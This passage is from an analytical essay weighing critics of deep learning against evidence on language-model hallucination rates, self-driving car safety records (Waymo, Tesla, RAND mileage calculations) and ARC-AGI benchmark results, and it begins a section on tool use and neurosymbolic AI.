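The increase in April 2025 attracted a lot of attention because o3 and o4-mini were OpenAI's newest reasoning models. On PersonQA, another of the company's tests, which asks about public figures, the hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. Marcus cited o3 as a sign that the problem was not going away. He was right that the rate had risen, but o3 had slightly more knowledge than o1. It answered questions that o1 would have declined, and got most of them wrong. OpenAI similarly said that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more correct ones and more false ones. The company attributed o4-mini's result partly to its smaller size, which leaves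 it with less world knowledge.

That September, OpenAI published a clearer comparison. In a new run of SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, while the small reasoning version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the other 52%. The two models had similar accuracy, and a ranking on that measure would still have put o4-mini first, although the newer model gave roughly a third as many wrong answers.

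The same thing happened with larger models in 2026. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, also consists of factual questions to be answered without web search. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions declined. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that this rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points.

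These percentages are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all questions. If the older model got 50 of 100 questions right, it would get 46 wrong and decline 4. GPT-6 Astra would get 54 right and about 23 wrong, and decline about 23. That is a big improvement, but when GPT-6 Astra didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer about half the time instead of declining. Lower rates are possible. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that answered far fewer questions correctly than the leading ones, had scored 26% on the test in November 2025.

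A year later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second for factual knowledge. It based the ranking on accuracy, which counts a declined question the same as a wrong answer.

Web search helps a great deal. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tested models with search turned on, using prompts like those ChatGPT users send. It found a major factual error in 4.8% of GPT-5's answers when the model reasoned first, compared with 22% of o3's. Search is not the only reason these rates are lower than those on SimpleQA, because ordinary prompts are easier than SimpleQA's questions. Both models had search, so GPT-5's improvement over o3 must also have come from the model or its training.

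Even with the right source, however, a model can give the wrong answer. Marcus cited a study in which models answered 60 questions about CNN articles they had been given, and hallucinated at rates between 15% and 60%. He called even 15% "pathetic" for what was effectively an open-book exam, which is harsh but fair. The theorems don't make these errors unavoidable, since Kalai and Vempala note that a system can compare its answer with the source and filter out what doesn't match.

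### The price of never being wrong

A model that declines more often answers fewer questions. Kalai and colleagues summarise proofs by other theorists that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Hallucination is therefore unfixable only in the sense that no system can answer every question and never be wrong, which is also true of neurosymbolic systems and people.

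The critics have a stronger case against a model trained only to predict text. Such a model will invent rare facts at a rate that its developers can estimate in advance, and cleaner data won't stop it. But companies can train the model further before releasing it, and none of these proofs shows that a finished chatbot must be wrong often. In May 2025 Marcus made his own claim cautiously, writing that language models "on their own may never be able to" check facts reliably. He may be right, but a company that wants a reliable product can give its model a search engine.

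## Do the delays of self-driving cars show that rare cases cannot be learned?

Self-driving cars worked well in demonstrations years before the public could hail one, and critics of deep learning often cite them as a warning. Ordinary driving is repetitive, so a network can learn it quickly from examples. The long tail is harder to learn because it consists of many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. According to the long-tail argument, these situations are so varied that more data will never cover them, so a good demonstration is weak evidence that a car is ready for the public.

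In Nautilus, Marcus gave the example of a Tesla that failed to recognise a hand-held stop sign. The sign partly hid the person holding it and wasn't at the roadside, where stop signs normally are, so the human driver had to take over. Marcus warned that the industry had "largely banked on scaling" and that tens of billions of dollars of investment might come to nothing.

### How long is the tail?

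Whether the argument is right depends on how many kinds of rare event there are. Suppose there are a million kinds, and a car meets each of them once in 100 million miles on average. It will then meet some odd event about every 100 miles, so a 20-mile demonstration has an 82% chance of meeting none. If the events occur at random, the share of kinds that a fleet has never met after m million miles is

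e^(−m/100)

This falls from 99% after 1 million miles to about 7% after 271 million, the distance that driverless cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, had covered by June 2026.

Now suppose there are 100 million kinds of odd event, each 100 times rarer. A car still encounters one every 100 miles, but after 271 million miles the fleet has never encountered 97% of the kinds, and more driving would hardly help. A company can estimate how long the tail of rare events is by counting how many of the events it records are new, much as Turing's method estimates how many birthdays are missing from a training text. Its cars have to drive a long way before it can make that estimate.

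The argument also assumes that a car can handle only the kinds of events it has encountered before. But a car that stops for any large object in its path can stop for a person holding a sign without working out why the person is there. So rare cases are a barrier only if Marcus's broader claim, that networks generalise poorly, is also true of driving.

### Promises and a scorecard

The industry's own forecasts made the critics look right for years. The table gives five of them.

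| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ford, 2016: a robotaxi without a steering wheel by 2021 | Argo AI, the company Ford backed to develop the technology, closed in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017: a large robotaxi service in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened a limited service in 2022, and GM shut it down in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 electric Jaguars in the first two years of production | Waymo's whole fleet was about 4,500 cars in November 2026 |
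| Tesla, 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Tesla, October 2025: 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | A month later, the target was to double a fleet of about 30 |

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has kept a longer list, of 20 predictions by executives. Eighteen of them had come due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

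Brooks also publishes a yearly review of forecasts he made on 1 January 2018. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year.

| Brooks's forecast for US driverless taxis | Not before | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened a service in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ten major cities, using cars that people also drive themselves | 2025 | Waymo reached 14 cities in September 2026, with cars used only as taxis |
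| 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Brooks has already marked this forecast as correct |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |

He did much better than the executives, but his scoring method favors him. A forecast that something won't happen before 2028 is wrong only if it happens sooner, so it counts as correct even if the thing never happens. When Waymo's San Francisco service appeared about eight years before his date, he put the forecast in a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking it wrong, because people still help the cars remotely and the cars don't always stop where the passenger wants.

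Brooks's objection has some merit, since the companies had promised cars that would need no such help. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agreed to count services with remote helpers towards the 50 cities, although this looser standard worked against him, and he still expected to be right. But he can be too pessimistic. In January 2026 he thought Tesla was years from any realistic deployment of a taxi without a steering wheel, and one began carrying passengers that September.

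Other sceptics claimed too soon that they had been proved right. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and California suspended Cruise's permits. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as feeling "ultimately validated" and quoted Brooks's warning of another AI winter, but Waymo continued to operate its self-driving cars.

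### How many miles are enough?

Even a company with an excellent self-driving car would struggle to prove that it saves lives, because road deaths are so rare per mile. Americans suffered 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

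If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than F, a company needs this chance to be only 5%, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

With F = 1.09/100,000,000, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the easiest version of the test because it assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also considered stricter questions, and the last column of the table shows how long each would take to answer at the pace Waymo reported in 2026, more than 4 million miles a week.

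| What the fleet has to show | Miles | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| A death rate no worse than people's, with no deaths | 275 million | 16 months |
| Its death rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as people's | 8.8 billion | 42 years |
| A death rate 20% lower than people's | 11 billion | 54 years |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. This supports the critics' point about demonstrations, but the problem isn't specific to neural networks, because a car that ran entirely on hand-written rules would have to drive just as far to show it was safe.

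Waymo has now driven about as far as the easiest test requires, but that test allows no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, killing one person. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but the death still counts because the national death rate used for comparison also includes drivers who were not to blame. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately.

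### Waymo's record

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so Waymo can draw much firmer conclusions about injuries. Its figures cover 271.3 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
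|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

This means Waymo had about three of the most serious crashes, where average drivers would have had 58. The human injury rate is adjusted upward because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

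Waymo made these calculations itself, but it publishes the data behind them. In a peer-reviewed paper in Traffic Injury Prevention, which used the same method on the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The figure is now 93%, after almost five times as much driving.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, analysed about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than for human drivers. The exception was Austin, where the robotaxis had a higher crash rate than human drivers.

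All this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate, but it doesn't cover freeways or snow. Those gaps matter more as the company expands. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) lists Denver, where it snows, among the latest additions.

Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. In June it issued a recall to update the faulty software in almost 4,000 cars. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), some of the cars had driven into closed construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix.

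The same kind of failure happened again in November. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California barred the company from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had entered construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane fault, and it was still working on a fix.

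One of two recalls that followed is close to Marcus's example. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall affected all 4,488 of the company's cars, and that some had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. More than four years after Marcus's essay, the most successful driverless car in the country could still respond wrongly to a person directing traffic in the road.

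### People who help the cars

When a Waymo car is unsure what to do, it can ask a remote worker, who looks at its camera images and gives it information or an instruction. Other staff talk to passengers, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door left open. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars ask for help. Brooks cites a guess that they do so every few miles.

The arrangement broke down on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 that day. But they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm, and so many did so at once that the requests piled up. Stationary cars blocked intersections until the company suspended the service.

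A power cut like this is rare for any one car, but it affects the whole fleet at once. Safety figures per mile largely exclude such problems, because a car can block a junction without crashing. The Verge Today (2026) gives a more worrying example from March 2026, when a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

### Tesla's much shorter record

In July 2026 Tesla said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" covers every injury, that distance is too short to show much about safety. A fleet that crashed at the human rate in Waymo's table would average 1.4 injury crashes over 380,000 miles and would have none about 24% of the time. By RAND's method, the mileage would rule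 out only an injury-crash rate more than twice the human rate.

On 3 September Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. The next day the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, said it was evaluating the launch. *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets* (Holt, 2026) reports that the agency would review how Tesla had certified the car. The Cybercab had been in eight crashes by mid-November, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). We can't tell whether eight is a lot without knowing how many miles the cars drove and how severe each crash was.

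### Was it a barrier or a delay?

One reading of this history is that the critics were right about the delay but wrong to conclude that rare cases cannot be learned. Waymo's cars routinely meet pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights. Their injury rates could hardly be so low if they regularly mishandled unusual situations. The company also expanded from five cities to 14 in nine months, which would be difficult if its cars had to learn each city's oddities from scratch.

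Defenders of hybrids can answer that Waymo relied on more than training a network on extra driving data. Its cars carry lasers and radar as well as cameras, and Quartz (2026) notes that they drive only on roads the company has mapped. Tesla is the better test of scaling because it relies on cameras and on networks trained with video from its customers' cars, and it is years behind Waymo. But Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and has had far longer to work on a driverless taxi, so the comparison doesn't show how much of Tesla's lag is due to its method.

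The extra equipment only partly supports the case for hybrids. Lasers give a network better data, but they aren't symbolic. A map is closer to what Marcus recommends, because it is an explicit record of where the lanes and stop signs are, which engineers can inspect and correct. Remote helpers show that the software still needs human help, but they aren't evidence for either side.

School buses are an awkward case for both sides. The law requires drivers to stop when a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. That rule is easy to write down, and the situation arises every school day, so it is hardly rare. Waymo's cars nevertheless passed stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin. The company said it had fully deployed a fix by 17 November 2025, but The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after that date. A written rule works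 only if the car's neural networks first recognise the bus and its signals.

On balance, the delays don't show that rare cases can't be learned. Waymo found that it could avoid most injuries without learning every rare case, because a car that slows down, stops and asks for help is usually safe. At least on city streets, rare cases now lead to more blocked junctions than injuries. The critics' argument remains much stronger on freeways, where stopping is itself dangerous.

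### Are language models like cars?

Driving requires very high reliability. At the rate in Waymo's table, human drivers have a crash that seriously injures or kills someone about once every 4.8 million miles, which is nearly 700 million seconds of driving at 25 miles an hour. Most driving mistakes do no harm, but a driver who made a dangerous one every million seconds would be far worse than average.

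A language model that made one serious mistake in a thousand answers could still be very useful, because its user has time to check. A programmer can run the code before relying on it, and a lawyer can look up the cases. A company can therefore sell a language model with an error rate that would be unsafe in a driverless car, so the history of self-driving cars is a poor guide to how soon language models will become useful, or how capable they will get.

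In other ways, the problem is harder for language models. Waymo chooses its streets and can suspend the service when the power fails, but people can ask a chatbot about anything. Brooks expects companies to succeed with language models by surrounding them with mechanisms that limit what they can say and do, much as Waymo limits where its cars can go.

The comparison with cars is closest when a model acts on its own and nobody checks the result in time. An agent that sends a payment or changes a patient's prescription may not be able to undo it. Before letting an agent work unsupervised, a company needs evidence about rare failures, and RAND's formula applies there too. If a harmful error is acceptable only once in a million actions, the agent has to complete about 3 million actions without one before the company can be 95% confident that it meets the standard. Software can be tested on many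 of those actions in simulation much faster than a car can drive, but the tests provide evidence about rare failures only if the simulation includes the rare cases.

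## Did reasoning models and the ARC-AGI results answer the critics?

In 2019 François Chollet published the test now called ARC-AGI, in which every question presents a new situation. Language models did so poorly on it for the next five years that their scores became some of the best evidence against scaling.

### Skill and intelligence

Chollet explained the idea behind the test in his paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". If two people become equally good at a card game, one after five hands and the other after five thousand, they have the same skill, but the first learned it much more efficiently. Chollet defines intelligence as that efficiency. A fair comparison has to allow for what each learner already knew, how much practice each had and how far the new task differs from the practice. A company can make a model skilled at a familiar kind of task by training it on enough data, so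 on this view a high score on such a task is weak evidence of intelligence.

The test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows usually about three examples of an input grid and the output grid it should become. The solver has two attempts to produce the output for a new input.

In an invented puzzle of this kind, each input shows several coloured shapes on a black background, and each output shows only one shape. A person comparing the examples notices that the output is always the largest shape, repainted in the colour of the smallest. The next puzzle needs a different rule, perhaps one about symmetry or falling objects.

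The puzzles need no language or specialist facts. They do require some knowledge, such as basic geometry, small numbers and the idea of an object, which children typically learn before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

On the original ARC-AGI puzzles, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. After four years of scaling, language models still scored well below the winner of a 2020 contest, a crude search program that reached about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, models without reasoning training still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. These results are strong evidence for the critics' narrowest claim,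 that more text and bigger networks would not be enough.

### Training a model to work things out

Researchers had known since 2022 that language models get more questions right if they write out their steps. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1, released in September 2024, good at this. OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method for R1 in January 2025.

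The model makes a group of attempts, say 16, at a problem whose answer software can check. Each attempt earns a reward r of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software then compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in unsuccessful ones less likely, without anyone marking the individual steps. This training raised the score of R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first version, on a difficult school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. Its answers grew much longer during training, and it began going back to check its work.

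The computation a model uses to write out its working is called test-time compute. Users can increase it by asking for many attempts, then take the most common answer.

Supporters of scaling see all this as more scaling. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with the computation used for both reinforcement learning and answering, much as loss had fallen with more computation in pre-training. Nat McAleese, a researcher at the company, said o1's successor, o3, came from scaling up reinforcement learning further.

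In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that o3 "proves that architecture is everything" and that more computation on GPT-4 could not have produced its results. He speculated that o3 searched through many possible lines of working while another model judged them. "Architecture" is an odd word for the change, since OpenAI had announced a new way of training and using a language model, not a new network design.

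Chollet was right that scaling up the old training method would not have been enough. But another way of training neural networks supplied what was missing, and companies immediately began scaling that up too.

### The o3 demonstration

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize had tested an early version on 100 puzzles that were not public.

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
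|---|---|---|---|
| Lower computation | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 172 times as much | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The costs are ARC Prize's later estimates, based on the price of a related model. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. The extra computation roughly halved the error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%, but was very expensive.

Chollet called o3's ARC-AGI result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." His assessment mattered because he had been one of the best-known sceptics. He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

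The next day, in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, Marcus called the best results "truly impressive" but complained about the cost, citing an estimate that the most accurate version cost about 1,000 times as much as hiring people online. He also suspected that o3 worked only where a company could generate huge numbers of practice problems in advance.

In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Marcus's main objection was that OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, which would be about 300, while people need only the few examples in front of them. He accepted that the rules allowed this, since the public puzzles exist to show solvers what to expect, but he thought the presentation had misled viewers. He wanted results for the same model without that training, and he said Chollet agreed that this would have been the best test.

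Nobody published that test, but results from the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 come close. OpenAI said it had not directly trained this version on ARC-AGI, though the model's training data probably included some of the puzzles from the internet. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few to score.

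In *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, Marcus wrote that he was getting "Theranos vibes". But OpenAI had confirmed that the released model was a different one and used less computation, so this was not a failed replication. His complaint was stronger on consumer grounds, since the public could not buy the system in the demonstration. The released model's 53% score matters more for the scientific argument. It suggests that the practice puzzles and extra computation had helped the demonstration system, but also that a model without them could score about ten times as high as GPT-4o.

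The objection about cost didn't last. In December 2025 ARC Prize verified that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle, about 390 times cheaper than o3's best run a year earlier.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the problem of practice

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the original test, but its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle. The released version of o3 scored under 3%.

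Progress was slow at first. The best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest reached 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle. Late that year Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, at 81 cents a puzzle. The company Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 a puzzle, with a harness that had the model repeatedly check and revise its answers. In February 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, at about $14 a puzzle.

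The foundation doubts that such scores measure adaptation alone. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could repeatedly ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of puzzles, few of the private test puzzles would be unfamiliar. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to colours by the puzzles' standard number code, such as 3 for green, although the prompt never mentioned the code or the name of the test.

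That shows Gemini's training data included ARC puzzles, but not that Google trained it on millions of imitations. Still, Marcus had raised the same worry about o3. If he was right, companies had improved their models' skill through practice on similar puzzles, as Chollet had warned in 2019 that they could.

Very small networks make the results harder to explain by size. Chollet and colleagues describe one with 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another, with 76,000 parameters, starts each puzzle with random weights and adjusts them using only that puzzle's examples. It solved 20% of one ARC-AGI-1 set, four times GPT-4o's score on a different set. These networks are useless for anything else, but they show that a neural network can learn a new rule from a few examples without training on large amounts of text.

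*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the 2026 contest passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the mark ARC Prize had set for its grand prize, with systems that had to run offline on limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with a compressed open model. Several agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent revises their answers. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices. The builders of such entries knew exactly which test they were preparing for, so the results are evidence of what specialised engineering can do.

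### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a very different test on 25 March. It has 135 games, played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has only a few possible actions and is not told the controls or the aim, and each level builds on earlier ones. In the game cd82, one action turns a container and another dips or pours paint, and the player has to discover that the aim is to copy a small picture in the corner.

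The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If people's benchmark for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a small bonus for beating people. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15.

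At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The leading models were bad at the games, but the scoring formula makes poor play look almost like no progress. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, with five times as many actions as people, would score 0.04 × 1/15, or about 0.3%.

The announcement's claim that "Humans score 100%" means that the games are within people's abilities, not that an average person would score 100%. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them completed it. The benchmark for each level is roughly the median for the people who finished it, so those who gave up don't affect it.

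### What went wrong in the replays

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compares 160 recorded games with correct strategies. Coding agents made the comparisons, and people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not why it mattered. By its sixth step in cd82, Opus had identified one action that turned the container and another that released paint, but it never combined them into a plan for copying the picture.

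Models also misidentified the games as ones from their training data. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a falling-sand simulation and another game, about combining keys, as Breakout.

A model could win a level without understanding it. Opus completed the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the next one required pushing objects into matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from its mistaken theory.

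These are very close to the failures that Marcus and other critics describe. The models saw the pieces but didn't form an accurate model of how the game worked, and they fell back on familiar patterns. The criticism fairly described the models of early 2026, although part of the problem turned out to have another cause.

### How much was the harness?

OpenAI argued in July 2026 that the official harness made its models forget what they had worked out. It discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from whatever it had written in its reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two remedies: keeping the reasoning between actions, and summarising older material when the conversation gets too long. With both, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of the game cd82.

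The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting score of 38.3% with the model's official 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is probably unfair to Opus. OpenAI's title says its scores tripled, which fits a rise from 13.3% better than one from 7.8%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 13.3% as the model's score on the easier public games.

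Chollet accepted OpenAI's general point, saying that settings available to every customer were fair if the testers reported them clearly, but that harnesses built for the benchmark were not. ARC Prize's own early trials supported that distinction. A harness designed around three public games lifted Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game but left it at 0% on a different one. Zeng and colleagues' harness, which has models write each game's rules as a program and test them, reached about 99% on the public games with existing models, but this is weaker evidence of how it would perform on the private ones.

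ARC Prize now reports two scores, one from its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and one that uses the memory features of the model's provider. The table gives the main results on the semi-private games.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | Not reported |
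| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (by December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (by December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (by December) | 81.2% | Not reported |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness with GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result. The harness explains the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, but it can't explain most of the improvement since July. With similar memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, probably on easier games. Even on the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in under nine months.

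Memory raised scores more than extra reasoning did. With its provider's features, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". On the standard harness, raising the effort from low to maximum lifted its score from 17.5% to 62.7%. The higher effort also made the run cheaper, presumably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves.

### Learning faster than people

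At maximum effort and with its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human benchmark on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize said it had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues had written that machines able to adapt very efficiently and produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" remained "firmly within the realm of science fiction", but by September the part about efficient adaptation looked dated.

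This is the strongest answer yet to Chollet's original complaint, because the test measures learning and not just skill. But it counts only what the model does inside the game. Chollet's 2019 definition also accounts for earlier experience, and Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People also have years of experience, so nobody has a simple way to make the comparison fair.

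Astra's 99.9% run was also expensive, at about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. People earned roughly $13 a game plus $5 for each one they completed. Marcus's objection to o3's cost still applies, but the ratio of the model's cost to human pay has fallen from around 900 to about 20, even though the test is harder.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive and probably a real advance. Astra had kept track of the games in a compact, algebra-like notation of its own. Marcus had campaigned for symbolic models of the world, and he found this "extraordinarily" vindicating. He thought the key question was how robust the ability was, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. His doubt is reasonable because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. But he had made a similar point about o3, and models had since learned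 to discover the rules and goals for themselves.

### Is each version built to be failed?

ARC Prize has released a harder test each time models have caught up, so defenders of AI can complain with some justification that sceptics will always have a new failure to quote. The designers look for tasks that people can do and current models can't, so a very low score at launch is partly a result of the design.

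ARC Prize replies that it measures the gap between people and machines, so the test has to change as the gap does. In 2024 Chollet set an end point for the series, writing that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks easy for ordinary people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". Anyone can check that prediction, and the trend so far is against the sceptics. Models took about five years to pass 85% on the original test. They came within half a percentage point of that score on ARC-AGI-2 in eleven months, and, using the providers' memory features, passed it on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months.

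Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent genuinely new ideas. This version may be harder to defend, because most people would struggle to do that too. Unless the new tasks are still easy for ordinary people, an AI's failure on them would not be evidence of the gap that Chollet set out to measure.

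## When language models use code and proof checkers, are the critics vindicated?

A language model that is bad at long multiplication can write a line of Python to do it. A model that has found a mathematical proof can write it in Lean, a programming language whose checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. Python and Lean both apply explicit rules to symbols, as Gary Marcus has wanted AI systems to do since 2001. He therefore counts much of AI's recent progress as a victory for neurosymbolic AI.

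If he is right, rapid progress doesn't count against the critics, because bigger neural networks weren't its main cause. Whether he is right depends on how much the symbolic software contributed.

### Two claims of vindication

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) traced the change to Code Interpreter, a 2023 feature that lets OpenAI's models run Python. He illustrated the benefit with small crossword grids. Without code, ChatGPT gave 4 down as "REACT" when the letters in its grid spelled "RCRCT". OpenAI's o3, which could write a program for the job, built valid grids faster than he could.

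Marcus's main evidence was a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, which showed scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. More computation without tools brought diminishing returns, while tools raised the scores a lot. Marcus called the chart one of the most vindicating things he had ever seen.

Grok 4 scored about 25% without tools and 39% with them, but xAI had given it web search as well as Python, so part of the gain came from looking things up. Four months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools, so Grok's 25% was not the limit for a model working without them.

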